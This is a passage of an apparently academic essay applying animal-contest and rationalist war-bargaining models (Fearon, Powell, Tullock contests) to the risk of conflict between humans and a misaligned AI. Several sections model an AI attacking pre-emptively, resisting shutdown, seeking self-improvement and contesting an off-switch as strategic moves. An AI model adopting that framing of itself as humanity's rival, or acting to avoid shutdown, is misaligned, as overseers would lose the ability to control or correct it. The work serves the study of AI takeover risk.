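A simplified calculation makes the point. Let V be the value of the prize, F the value of the rest of the animal's life, and p its chance of winning a fight to the death. If it retreats, it keeps F. If it fights, it gets V + F with probability p and otherwise nothing. It should fight if

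p > F / (V + F).

When the future is worth nine times as much as the prize, an animal should fight only if its chance of winning is above 90%. Both animals can't have that chance, so at least one should leave. When the future is worth a quarter of the prize, the threshold falls to 20%, so both should fight if each has between a 20% and an 80% chance of winning. When the future is worth nothing, both should fight at almost any odds.

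The range of odds at which both animals will fight is always centred on an even match. If the future is worth more than the prize, there are no odds at which both will fight. As the future loses value, the range widens until it covers every possible match. Close matching therefore makes the most difference when the animals have something to lose but not too much. Kinship narrows the range a little. If r is the proportion of genes that two rivals share through common descent, fatal fighting can arise when the future is worth less than (1 − r) times the prize. Unrelated animals may therefore fight to the death when the future is worth less than the prize, and full brothers when it is worth less than half the prize.

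Insects that live inside a single fruit have almost no future outside the contest. Science News describes male fig wasps that have no wings and can't leave the fig they hatched in. With scissor-like jaws, they behead as many rivals as they can, and the last survivor mates with all the females. Some female fig wasps also kill each other. Squeezing into a fig often tears off a female's wings, so that fig is probably the only place she will ever lay eggs. In one Brazilian species, researchers found 31 beheaded females among 84 wasps. A nematode worm that breeds inside insect larvae crushes its rivals with the same coiling movement it uses in mating.

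These animals also provide a test of whether the parity rule disappears when the loser would have nothing left to protect. *Mortal combat is the rational choice for wasps* reports that in some parasitoid wasps, whose young grow inside other insects, a rival's size considerably affects a male's chance of winning but not how eager he is to fight. The researchers argue that he has so little time and so few possible mates that fighting is always worthwhile, even if he will probably lose.

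At the other extreme, a bull caribou that loses one encounter can usually compete again. Of about 1,308 sparring matches between males in Alaska, only six became violent.

### Attacks on the outnumbered

A fig wasp may fight a stronger rival because it has nothing to lose. When chimpanzees, which have a lot to lose, kill, the victim usually has little chance of hurting them.

The primatologist Richard Wrangham proposed the imbalance-of-power hypothesis to explain these killings. Neighbouring chimpanzee communities are hostile to one another, and their members travel in parties that constantly change in size. A group of males near the border sometimes comes across a lone neighbour. Several can hold him down while others bite and beat him, so they can kill a competitor at almost no risk to themselves. Wrangham argued that hostility between groups and this kind of opportunity are together enough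 for lethal raiding to evolve.

The record of killings fits the hypothesis. In a 2014 survey in *Nature*, Michael Wilson and colleagues compiled 152 killings by chimpanzees from decades of fieldwork, 58 of them directly observed and the rest inferred or suspected. About two thirds were attacks on members of another community, and the attackers typically outnumbered their victims by 8 to 1. If violence were likeliest between closely matched groups, most of these deaths should have come from fights between parties of similar size.

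Military theory helps explain why numbers make killing so much safer. In *Assessment during Intergroup Contests*, Green, Briffa and Cant apply two laws that Frederick Lanchester developed during the First World War. The linear law covers battles in which the larger side holds its extra fighters in reserve, so the two sides meet in equal numbers. The square law covers battles in which the larger side can use all its fighters at once and gang up on its opponents.

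Suppose that eight equally good fighters attack a smaller group and kill all of it. Under the linear law, they lose about as many fighters as they kill. Under the square law in its usual form, the difference between the squares of the two sides' numbers stays constant during the battle. If A attackers face B defenders, the number of attackers left at the end is

√(A² − B²).

Against seven defenders, the eight attackers lose about four. Against four defenders they lose one, and against a single defender their expected loss is 0.06. An attack on an equal group would destroy both sides. Animals that can choose when to attack therefore have good reason to avoid even battles and wait until they heavily outnumber their opponents.

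Group size is the best-supported measure of a group's fighting ability, but other factors matter too. Green and colleagues note that wolf packs with more males can defeat larger packs. Large groups also have trouble getting everyone to take part, because each member shares in a victory but would rather let others take the risk. The Turkana, East African herders who raid their neighbours, beat and fine warriors who desert or show cowardice.

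### Battles between mongoose groups

Banded mongooses live in groups of roughly 10 to 30 adults, and these groups fight both mutual and one-sided battles. When two groups meet, they may cry out and form battle lines, and sometimes they bite and wrestle. In *Collective self-assessment in banded mongoose intergroup contests*, Rayner, Green and colleagues (2025) studied 633 of these meetings in Uganda over 21 years. Of the 510 they could classify, 230 became physical. Conflict between groups causes at least 10% of adult deaths with a known cause and 20% of infant deaths. Among mammals, only chimpanzees, wolves, lions and some human societies have comparable rates.

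Rayner and colleagues expected the groups to compare their strength, and tested this on the 253 meetings with enough data. Physical fighting was more likely when the losing group had more adult males, with an increase of one standard deviation multiplying the odds by about 1.7. If the losers had been comparing themselves with their opponents, more males in the winning group should have made fighting less likely. The estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction, but it was too uncertain to rule out a small deterrent effect.

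So the groups seem to have relied on their own numbers. Rayner and colleagues suggest that mongooses have little time to count their opponents before a clash but can learn the strength of their own group over months. When they modelled the possibility that a few bold individuals might start fights and draw everyone else in, they still found support for self-assessment.

The original models of self-assessment assume that contestants never touch and that the toll of a contest builds up gradually. In 34 of the 36 species for which biologists had found evidence of self-assessment, contests violated assumptions like these. The statistical pattern may be right, but the models don't yet explain why it would appear in animals that bite and claw each other.

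In Rayner and colleagues' field observations, most mongooses that died had become separated from their group and been overwhelmed by several attackers. A battle between two large groups could create the opportunity for a killing, but the killing itself was not a close contest. The researchers measured escalation only by whether a meeting became physical, and they assumed that both groups took part, so a pack that cornered a straggler would count the same as two packs that fought each other.

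Even animals that compare themselves with others may be looking for an easy target. Male gelada monkeys either lead a harem or live as bachelors and try to take one over. Benítez, Pappano and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence for mutual assessment in a wild primate*, played recorded calls to 20 leaders and 20 bachelors. Leaders paid more attention to the calls of high-quality males, while bachelors, who had something to gain by attacking, were more likely to approach the calls of low-quality males. In 291 natural displays, males were also more likely to join in with callers of similar quality, which looks more like the parity rule. But most of these males were harem leaders, who pose no threat to each other, so their matched displays were not the start of a fight.

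The parity rule therefore applies to mutual fights, in which both animals choose to stay and each can harm the other. It doesn't predict when the strong will kill the weak, because a one-sided attack becomes safer for the attacker as the gap widens. All of these studies also concern members of the same species, which have similar bodies and usually want the same things. Conflict between species can differ. Lions hunt gazelles even though gazelles are much weaker, and a gazelle can't end the attack by giving up.

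## Why would two sides fight when both could gain from a deal?

Most rival animals can only fight or leave, but people, states and presumably capable AI systems can also divide what they both want. Since fighting usually destroys part of the prize, some division should leave both sides better off than a fight would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) called the fact that wars still happen the central puzzle about war. Solving it requires showing why the two sides didn't agree beforehand on something like the expected result and avoid the losses of fighting. Showing that a leader might think a war worth those losses is not enough.

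### The bargaining range

In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100. If they can't agree, they can fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of taking all the money. Fighting is therefore worth $50 − $20, or $30, to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses a slightly different version. Sides A and B want a pot of size 1. If they fight, A wins everything with chance p, B wins with chance 1 − p, and the fight destroys a fraction d of the pot. On average, fighting gives A p(1 − d) and gives B (1 − p)(1 − d). A will therefore accept any share x above p(1 − d), and B will let A have x as long as the remainder is worth more than fighting. Both prefer a deal when

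p(1 − d) < x < 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

These divisions make up the bargaining range. The upper end equals p(1 − d) + d, so the range is d wide whatever p is. If a fight would destroy a fifth of the pot, evenly matched sides can settle on any share for A between 0.40 and 0.60. If A has a 90% chance of winning, they can settle between 0.72 and 0.92. (Goldstein applies the same model to AI and humanity but gives the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is what B expects from fighting, not the most B would concede.)

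Parity alone therefore causes no war. A change in strength alters who gets what, but both sides still gain from peace.

A mismatch between what a side has and what it could win is more likely to start a dispute. With d at 0.2, fighting is worth 0.40 to a side with an even chance of winning, so it has no reason to attack if it already holds half the pot but a good reason if it holds only a tenth. In the second case, its rival should hand over another 0.30, because that leaves the rival with 0.60, compared with an average of 0.40 from war. A misaligned AI that owned almost nothing could therefore have reason to attack long before parity, but if both sides knew the odds, humans would still do better to concede a share than to fight.

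In Fearon's version, each side pays a fixed $20 to fight, so both can gain on average from fighting over the $100 only when each has between a 20% and an 80% chance of winning. Someone with a 10% chance would lose $10 on average and should walk away with nothing, as a small animal does after a display. Close rivals therefore need an agreement to stay at peace, while very unequal ones may stay at peace as long as the weaker side knows it is weaker.

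Rivals can always draw lots for a prize that seems impossible to divide. Fearon mentions one such prize, the Spanish throne, where a dispute over which prince should take it led to the Franco-Prussian War. A lottery can give each side the same chance of winning as a war would, without the destruction. Mafia families have apparently shared out construction contracts this way to avoid fighting over them. But as Powell points out, whoever loses the draw can still start a war. A prize that can't be split therefore leads to war only if the sides can't bind themselves to accept the result.

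### Disagreement about the odds

The two sides may not agree about who would win. Let a be A's estimate of its own chance and b be B's estimate of A's chance. A insists on at least a(1 − d), and B will concede at most b(1 − d) + d. No deal is possible if

a − b > d / (1 − d).

When d is 0.2, the limit is 0.25. If A thinks it has a 65% chance of winning and B thinks A has a 35% chance, A insists on at least 0.52 of the pot, but B will offer at most 0.48.

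The limit rises quickly as fighting becomes more destructive. If a war would destroy 5% of the pot, a disagreement of slightly more than 5 percentage points about their odds of winning is enough to rule out a deal. If it would destroy half the pot, the limit is 100 percentage points, so two sides that were each certain of victory could still agree to split the pot equally.

Russia and Japan disagreed by far more than that before their war of 1904. According to Fearon, Russian leaders were almost sure they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Suppose "almost sure" meant 95%. Then the two sides' estimates of Japan's chances were 45 points apart, and a deal would have been possible only if war would destroy more than about 31% of what was at stake. The Tsar's government didn't want a war in Asia, but it refused to make real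 concessions because it thought Japan wouldn't dare fight.

Russia and Japan would both have gained by sharing what they knew. Two rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same odds, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew far more about how much its own army had improved. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't simply tell the Russians this because they would have had no reason to believe a boast, and because explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

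The same incentive to bluff makes it hard to learn how much a rival cares about the prize. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The German government had already decided that some "blustering" from St Petersburg was certain, so the warning had little effect. A threat is more believable when it comes with a step that a bluffer would hesitate to take, such as mobilising an army. But the most convincing steps also tend to make war more likely.

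Lindsey (2015) argues in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that Fearon's explanation overstates how hard it has been to reveal strength honestly, because soldiers and leaders have found many ways to do it. For example, during difficult negotiations with Russia in 1887, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria, which made his position credible without giving up much. But this was a favourable case, because an ally is just as useful after an enemy learns about it. Disclosing a plan for a surprise attack, or a flaw that one side has found in the other's computer systems, would make it less useful.

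War doesn't require both sides to be overconfident. Suppose B holds the whole pot and makes A one final offer, knowing only that A's chance of winning is equally likely to be 30% or 70%. With d at 0.2, a strong A will accept 0.56 and a weak A will accept 0.24. If B offers 0.56, it avoids war for certain and keeps 0.44. If it offers 0.24, half the time it keeps 0.76, and half the time it fights a strong A in a war worth only 0.24 to B. The low offer gives B an average of 0.50, so B does better to make it and accept an even chance of war. When A's two possible chances of winning are equally likely, the low offer is better for B if they differ by more than d/(1 − d), the same limit as before.

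*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

### Why close matches produce bigger disagreements

As in the overconfidence model, mistakes matter most when the sides are nearly equal, here because the same error about strength then changes a side's estimated chance of winning more. Let g be A's lead in strength, and suppose that A's chance of winning is the standard normal cumulative distribution function at g. That chance is 50% when g is 0, 84% when g is 1 and 98% when g is 2. Suppose also that each side overestimates its own strength by 0.5.

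When the two sides are evenly matched, A thinks it is ahead by 0.5 and puts its chance of winning at 69%. B thinks A is behind by 0.5 and puts A's chance at 31%. They disagree by 0.38, so there is no deal when d is 0.2. When A's true lead is 2, A puts its chance at 99.4% and B puts it at 93.3%. They disagree by only 0.06, so a deal is easy.

The size of the errors determines how much parity matters. The last column of the table assumes that fighting destroys a fifth of the pot.

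| Each side overrates itself by | Disagreement at parity | Disagreement when A leads by 2 | A's true chance of winning when no deal exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.03 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 17% to 83% |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 5% to 95% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.4% to 99.6% |

With errors of 0.3, a deal exists at every level of strength. With errors of 2, no deal exists even when A leads by 2, because the weaker side still thinks the match is even. Whether the sides fight depends on how closely they are matched only when errors are moderate.

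Disagreement can instead rise with the capability gap if each side's errors grow with it. If each side overrates itself by 0.5 at parity but by 2 when A leads by 2, disagreement rises from 0.38 to 0.50.

The direction of the errors also matters. If each side underrated itself, there would be more room for a deal, and close rivals would have the most. With errors of 0.5 at parity, A would think it had a 31% chance of winning and B would think A had a 69% chance. A would accept as little as 0.25 of the pot and B would concede as much as 0.75, so the bargaining range would be two and a half times as wide as when both know the truth.

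*Information, Power, and War* (Reed, 2003) reached a similar conclusion about states, using a bargaining game in which a challenger doesn't know how much the defender would concede. As states approach parity, the challenger lacks more of the information it needs, and armed conflict becomes more likely. The final-offer example above shows why. Suppose A's strength could be either of two values 1 unit apart. Near parity, A's chance of winning might be 31% or 69%, and B does better to gamble on a low offer. If A is far ahead, its chance might be 93% or 99%, and B does better by making the slightly higher offer.

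Legal scholars have tested a similar argument on lawsuits. In George Priest and Benjamin Klein's 1984 model, each party estimates, with some error, how far the defendant's conduct was from the legal standard, and they go to trial if they can't agree on a settlement. If the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly at the standard and the defendant's estimate is one standard deviation less favourable to the plaintiff, they put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50% and 16%. If the plaintiff thinks the case falls two standard deviations short, the same difference produces estimates of about 2% and 0.1%. Close cases should therefore reach trial more often, and if the parties' estimates are accurate enough, plaintiffs should win about half of the trials.

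*The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) finds strong support for the idea that cases that go to trial are not typical of all disputes, but only modest support for the 50% prediction. Most other models of lawsuits don't make that prediction, and it is hard to test because nobody knows who would have won the cases that settled. So even large numbers of lawsuits, which are far better recorded than wars, have not clearly confirmed that disputes turn into fights mainly when they are close.

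### When fighting is cheap for the strong

A very uneven fight may do little damage, and Goldstein assumes that the damage, d, shrinks as the gap in power grows. In the bargaining model, a smaller d narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting, so even a slight disagreement about who would win can rule out a deal.

Suppose that an AI leads humans by 2, each side still overrates itself by 0.5, and a fight would destroy 2% of the pot. A deal is then possible only if the two sides' estimates of the humans' chance of winning differ by no more than about 2 percentage points, and they differ by about 6. Humans think they have a 6.7% chance, so they insist on about 6.5% of the pot. The AI thinks humans have a 0.6% chance and will give up no more than 2.6%. The two sides would go to war over the difference, about 4% of the pot. If both errors and damage behave like this, conflict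 could remain likely even when one side is far ahead. The fight would destroy far less of the pot than one between equals, but the losers would still lose everything they had.

More destructive weapons don't always make war less likely. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) study a game in which each side can seize disputed territory and dare the other to respond. Making conflict more destructive can make war more likely in this game, because each side expects the other to give way and so becomes bolder about seizing territory. They suggest that this could explain the many provocations of the Cold War. In 1960, for example, Khrushchev supported the Cuban revolution, apparently convinced that the United States would back down rather than risk a major war.

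Baliga and Sjöström also find a peak in the risk of conflict that doesn't depend on either side misjudging its strength. They consider a weak rising power facing a stronger, established one that holds most of the territory. As the rising power gains strength, it becomes more willing to make demands, and the established power becomes more willing to concede. If the established power starts out much stronger, or its share of the territory matches its greater strength, a small gain by the rising power makes conflict more likely. Once the rising power is strong enough, conflict becomes less likely again because the established power is so ready to back down. This supports the idea that risk is highest somewhere in the middle, though not necessarily at equal strength.

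### When one side is growing stronger

Some wars begin only after the two sides understand each other. Powell notes that British leaders were very unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and made a series of concessions to try to satisfy him. They became willing to fight as they grew more certain of what he wanted. Ignorance also does not easily explain long civil wars, since after a few years both sides usually know each other's strength well. In the assessment models of animal fights, by contrast, a contest ends once one animal learns that it is weaker.

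A commitment problem can explain these cases. Both sides prefer a deal to fighting, but the deal fails because one of them can't be trusted to keep it later. The clearest example is a power shift, in which one side's chance of winning falls over time.

Suppose a new pot of size 1 arrives every period. A pot next period is worth δ times as much as one now, so δ (delta) measures patience. The winner of a war gets every pot from then on, but the damage shrinks each one by the fraction d. The declining side's chance of winning is p₁ now and p₂ from the next period onwards.

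If the declining side fights now, it gets p₁(1 − d)/(1 − δ) on average. If it waits, its rival can give it at most the whole of the current pot. From the next period, the rival can fight for an average of (1 − p₂)(1 − d) per pot, so it won't settle for less. The declining side does better to fight now if

p₁(1 − d) + δ(1 − p₂)(1 − d) > 1.

If d is 0.2 and δ is 0.9, all the pots together are worth 10 in today's terms. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning is about to drop from 90% to 10%. War now is worth 7.2 to it and 0.8 to its rival, so a deal that gave them 7.5 and 2.5 would be better for both. But once the rival is strong, it can insist on 0.72 of every pot, so the declining side can count on at most 3.52 by waiting. Because that is less than 7.2, it attacks, even though both sides agree about the odds.

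Fearon stresses that in a preventive war, the declining side attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear being attacked. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

If both sides are very patient, so that δ is close to 1, the condition for a single drop simplifies to

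p₁ − p₂ > d / (1 − d).

The limit is again 0.25 when d is 0.2. A single drop from 90% to 80% leaves room for a deal, but a drop from 90% to 10% does not. Goldstein thinks AI could produce unusually sudden shifts, because new abilities can appear abruptly as systems grow and AIs may help improve AIs.

### How slow is slow enough?

A fall from 90% to 10% can also come in eight steps of 10 points. Each step is smaller than 25 points, so none would cause a war on its own. But a far-sighted declining side also considers what it will get after the decline. It can claim at most all of each pot while the decline lasts, and can expect to keep only 0.28 of each pot afterwards. Whether that is better than fighting at the start depends on how much it values the distant pots.

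With a discount factor (δ) of 0.88, a decline spread over eight steps is slow enough for a peaceful deal. With δ at 0.95, the declining side would attack at the start unless the same decline took at least 19 steps, and with δ at 0.99, it would have to take about 94. Krainin (2015) showed more generally that slow but persistent shifts in power can cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. A gradual decline therefore reassures a side that thinks mainly about the next few years more than it reassures one that worries about its permanent position.

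The speed of a decline can also matter for more practical reasons, which the model leaves out. A slow decline gives the weakening side time to find allies, build up its own strength or come to terms with its rival.

Preventive war can come well before parity. If humans have a 90% chance of winning and expect it to fall to 50% in the next period, patient humans have a reason to attack while they are still far stronger. A drop of the same size encourages war less if it comes later, because the declining side is then weaker and has less to gain from an immediate fight. With d at 0.2, a fall from 90% to 50% leads to war if δ is above 0.70, while a fall from 50% to 10% does so only if δ is above about 0.83. The rising side also need not be about to overtake its rival. The political scientist Jack Levy notes that even a limited shift can weaken the stronger state's bargaining position enough to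 provoke a strike.

Parity may still matter indirectly, because steady growth in strength changes the odds fastest when the sides are close. If AI gains 1 unit of strength per period and humans start with a lead of 2.5, the humans' chance of winning on the curve used earlier falls from 99% to 93%, then to 69%, 31% and 7%. Only the drop from 69% to 31% is larger than 25 points. Humans who looked only one period ahead would therefore have a reason to attack only just before parity, but looking several periods ahead could give them a reason much earlier.

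### Striking first

A preventive attacker is worried about the distant future, while a pre-emptive one expects a fight very soon and wants to strike first. Fearon compares the pre-emptive case to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shoot-out. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so without a sheriff neither can trust the other.

Powell treats the advantage of striking first as a kind of power shift, because a side that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to attack first. No peaceful division is stable if striking first, rather than being attacked, raises a side's chance of winning by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the disputed value that fighting destroys. If d is 0.2, the threshold is 25 percentage points, so an even match becomes unstable when whichever side strikes first has more than a 62.5% chance of winning.

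Surprise can have the same effect when the sides' capabilities are far apart. Suppose an AI would have a 40% chance of winning if it attacked without warning but only 5% if humans tried to shut it down first. To keep it from attacking, humans would have to leave it at least 0.32 of the pot. They would want at least 0.76 to give up striking first. The two demands add up to more than the whole pot, although humans would win most of the time even if the AI struck first.

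Fearon doubts that an advantage in striking first often causes wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 greatly overestimated this advantage, but they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more plausible that the advantage narrows the range of stable deals and so makes other problems, such as bluffing, more dangerous.

### Concessions that change the odds

Sometimes the prize is a source of strength, such as a mountain pass that protects a border, so giving up a little territory might make the next demand harder to resist. Fearon showed in later work that this need not cause a war if each small concession changes the odds of winning one only slightly. The stronger side keeps asking for a little more, and the other keeps giving way because accepting each demand is slightly better than fighting. Sudden changes are more dangerous. In Powell's version of the model,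 where war destroys a fraction d of the prize, war is certain only if a concession shifts the odds by at least d/(1 − d).

Goldstein thinks humans and AI would have two disputes of this kind, over whether an AI may improve itself and whether it must have an off-switch. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited amount would shift some power to the AI. Fearon's result suggests this is too pessimistic if the improvements come in small steps, though a long series of peaceful concessions could still leave humans with very little. An off-switch is more like the mountain pass. If it is the main thing keeping an AI in check, giving it up could change the odds by much more than 25 points at once.

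Even when no concession is being considered and the odds of winning are stable, the two sides may fight because armed peace is too expensive. President Eisenhower raised this possibility in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state. He wrote that the cost of maintaining an overwhelming deterrent against the Soviet Union indefinitely might lead the United States to war or dictatorship, and that the country might have to consider whether it had a duty to start the war itself. In the example where a fight destroys a fifth of the pot, two equals who each hold half would each get 0.40 on average from a war that removed the need for weapons. Both would prefer to fight if each otherwise had to spend more than a tenth of the pot on deterrence in every period.

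## Have states and experimental subjects fought most when evenly matched?

In the bargaining model, equal strength does not cause war by itself, but it can make misjudgements more dangerous. Scholars of international relations have disagreed for decades about the overall effect of equal strength. Balance-of-power theorists expect two equally strong states to deter each other, while power transition theorists expect war when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant state.

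### Does equality deter?

Some theorists argue that balance prevents war because a state can't count on beating an equal, so it has reason to limit its demands. Quincy Wright argued that a world of two powers would be very unstable unless they were almost equal or had a frontier that was hard to cross. John Mearsheimer wrote in 1990 that great powers are most peaceful when they are most equal, whether there are two of them or several. Some versions also depend on third parties, because more alliances can form to stop an aggressor when many states have similar strength.

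A. F. K. Organski took the opposite view in *World Politics*, first published in 1958. He wrote that a much stronger state can get what it wants without fighting, and that the weaker one would be "plainly foolish to attempt battle". Organski and later Jacek Kugler and Douglas Lemke developed the idea into power transition theory. In this theory, a dominant state runs the international order to suit itself, and a rising state that dislikes the order puts up with it while it is weak. War becomes a danger when the challenger is about as strong as the leader. Either side may start it, since a leader that sees itself losing ground also has a reason to attack.

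Both schools accept that either side could win a war between equals. Balance-of-power theorists expect this uncertainty to make both sides careful, while power transition theorists think it gives the challenger its first real chance of winning. But power transition theory predicts war between equals only if one side is growing faster and is unhappy with what it has.

### Power and benefits

Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, pointed out that weakness has two opposite effects on the risk of war. A state that becomes weaker is more willing to accept any given demand, which favours peace. Its rival knows this and demands more, which makes resistance more likely. Organski stressed the first effect and balance-of-power theorists the second, and only a model that includes both can show which is larger.

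In Powell's model, two states take turns proposing how to divide a territory. The state that receives a proposal can accept it, make a counter-offer or attack. Both know p, here the first state's chance of winning a war, but neither knows how willing the other is to fight. The probability of war depends on the gap between p and q, the share of the territory that the first state already holds.

A state has a reason to attack only if it expects to end up with more than it already holds. If two states divide a territory equally and each would lose the equivalent of a tenth of it by fighting, neither has a reason to attack as long as the first state's chance of winning the whole territory is between 40% and 60%. If the first state holds only a fifth, that range is 10% to 30%, so military parity would give it a reason to attack.

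A dissatisfied state doesn't always go to war, because its rival can make concessions. But the rival doesn't know how much to concede. Suppose the first state holds a fifth of the territory, and its cost of war is equally likely to be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. If its chance of winning, p, is 30%, it would accept its present share whatever its cost of war. At 50%, there is an even chance that it would rather fight, and at 70% it almost certainly would. As in the final-offer example, the rival may do better to make a low offer and accept some risk of war.

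Powell's result agrees with the balance-of-power school only when the two states' shares are equal. It contradicts Organski more directly, since war in the model is most likely when power is very lopsided. An earlier model by Fearon implied instead that the distribution of power doesn't affect the probability of war. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman found that war was least likely when power was uneven, and that dissatisfaction didn't matter.

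Powell's model has only two states, and their strengths never change, so it can't show what happens while one is catching up, but it still allows comparisons between different moments. A misaligned AI would begin with little strength and probably no recognised share of anything. If it still had no share as it grew stronger, the gap between its power and its benefits would keep widening after parity, so the model gives no reason to expect the danger to peak there.

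### The record of wars

Studies of real wars have not settled the argument, and Powell lists their conflicting results. Randolph Siverson and Michael Tennefoss studied conflicts from 1815 to 1965 and found that an even distribution of power was more stable. William Moul studied serious disputes among the European great powers from 1815 to 1939 and found that a preponderance of power was more stable. Woosang Kim reached the same conclusion as Moul in a study of great-power wars going back to 1648. J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey found an even distribution safer in the nineteenth century and a preponderance safer in the twentieth. Zeev Maoz found no significant relationship in disputes from 1816 to 1976.

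Edward Mansfield's result looks most like a hump-shaped curve, but the risk of war peaked at moderate inequality, not at parity. War was least likely when power was either evenly distributed or heavily concentrated.

Singer and his colleagues, like Mansfield, measured how concentrated power was among the major powers as a group, while Reed, whose 2003 study put the danger near parity, looked at pairs of states. Power can be highly concentrated even when the two states most likely to fight a major war are evenly matched, as in a world with two equal superpowers and several much weaker states.

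If Powell is right about benefits, a study that records only power could link equal power to either peace or war. Equal power would look peaceful in a period when most rivals have similar shares of the benefits, and dangerous when the shares reflect an old victory and the losers have since recovered their strength. Something like this might explain why Singer and his colleagues' findings differ between the two centuries, though their result alone can't show it.

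Measuring power is another problem. Researchers usually measure a state's power with the Composite Index of National Capability. According to *Not All Bonds Are Created Equal* (2025), a statistical paper on disputes between states, the index combines military personnel, military spending, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. Researchers compare two states by dividing one state's score by the sum of both, so 0.5 counts as parity. A populous country with a poor army can get the same score as a small country with a very good one.

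The standard list of disputes is also broad, covering any deliberate threat, display or use of force by one government against another. A naval demonstration can count as a dispute, as an invasion does. A study of these disputes may therefore show when states challenge each other but not when they fight.

*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) found that the capability ratio predicts who wins disputes barely better than random guessing. A new measure, built from the same data with machine learning, predicted outcomes about ten times as well. The old ratio may do poorly partly because states that see an obvious imbalance settle before a dispute begins. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the new measure did so much better on the same disputes.

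A poor measure tends to hide real effects. Suppose that half of all pairs of states are evenly matched, and that an evenly matched pair averages two wars per thousand years while an unequal pair averages one. If the measure puts a third of the pairs in the wrong group, the apparent rates will be about 1.7 and 1.3. The evenly matched pairs' rate will then look only a quarter higher instead of twice as high, and with so few wars to count, that difference could easily disappear or reverse by chance.

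Carroll and Kenkel used their better measure to repeat a 2008 analysis of power and benefits by Reed and others. Contrary to the original conclusions, they found that conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits had a preponderance of power. This finding fits Powell's model and counts against the parity claim. It suggests that the most dangerous rival is one whose power far exceeds its share of the benefits. However, the result depends on how benefits are measured, and a state's benefits are even harder to measure than its strength.

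### How hard equals fight

How much effort two sides put into a fight is a separate question from whether it starts, and economists often study it with a contest model that Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. In the model, two sides compete for a prize worth V. Each chooses how much effort to spend. More effort improves a side's chance of winning, but neither side gets its effort back.

Suppose that the stronger side's effort counts a times as much as the weaker side's. If the stronger side spends x and the weaker spends y, the stronger wins with probability

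ax / (ax + y).

Each side should keep adding effort until one more unit raises its expected winnings by exactly one unit. For the stronger side, this means that aVy/(ax + y)² = 1. For the weaker side, aVx/(ax + y)² = 1. Both conditions can hold only if x and y are equal, and substituting one for the other shows that each side spends

aV / (1 + a)².

The table gives the results for a prize of 100. The last two columns show what each side gets on average after subtracting its effort.

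| Strength ratio (a) | Stronger side's chance of winning | Total effort | Stronger side's average payoff | Weaker side's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 48 | 36 | 16 |
| 4 | 80% | 32 | 64 | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 18 | 81 | 1 |

The two sides therefore fight hardest when they are equally strong. When one side is far ahead, the weaker side can do little to improve its chances, so it puts in less effort, and the stronger side can then do the same. Total effort falls only slightly near equality, from 50 to 48 as the strength ratio goes from 1 to 1.5.

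By the same numbers, equals have the most to gain from a deal. A contest between them wastes half the prize, whereas a contest at a ratio of 9 wastes less than a fifth, so the bargaining range is widest at parity. The contest model gives a reason for Goldstein's assumption that war does less damage as the gap in power grows. It also suggests that the two schools of international relations could both be partly right, if equals try harder to avoid war but fight more intensely once it begins.

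### An experiment with a coin

Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014), in *Parity Promotes Peace*, tested this idea with 180 students at an American university. The students competed in pairs for a prize of 100 laboratory francs, worth $4. In balanced pairs, one player's spending counted 1.5 times as much as the other's, and in unbalanced pairs it counted four times as much. Each pair played 15 rounds, then the players changed roles and partners for another 15.

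Half of the groups had to fight. As the model predicts, balanced pairs spent more than unbalanced pairs, about 55 francs a round compared with 45. Both amounts exceeded the predicted 48 and 32. Kimbrough and colleagues note that overspending also appeared in 28 of 30 earlier experiments.

In the other groups, the players could agree to let a fair coin decide who got the prize. If either refused, they fought. The coin toss was worth an average of 50 francs to each player, so the weaker one always did better to accept it. Fighting was worth 36 francs to the stronger player in a balanced pair but 64 in an unbalanced one. So in theory, the stronger player should accept the coin toss only if they are at most about 2.4 times as strong as their rival, a ratio that gives them about a 71% chance of winning a fight.

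The theory predicted that balanced pairs of students would never fight and unbalanced pairs always would, but balanced pairs fought 40% of the time and unbalanced pairs 63%. The stronger player usually caused the fight, refusing the coin in 60% of unbalanced rounds and 33% of balanced ones. One reason for the mistakes may be that the stronger player's expected loss from a wrong choice was only 14 francs.

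Conflict was thus more common between unequal players, but each fight did less damage. Unbalanced pairs that rejected the coin spent about 38 francs on the fight, while balanced pairs spent about 60. Over all rounds, including the peaceful ones, the average waste was almost identical, at 23.9 francs for unbalanced pairs and 24.2 for balanced ones. Parity therefore looks safer when judged by the number of fights, but not when judged by the total damage.

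The result depends heavily on the coin being fair. In an unbalanced pair, an 80–20 coin would have given the stronger player 80 francs on average and the weaker player 20, compared with 64 and 4 from fighting, so both should have accepted it. The fair coin gave the stronger player only 50 on average, less than it could expect from fighting, which is the mismatch between power and benefits that Powell describes.

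### When the deal reflects strength

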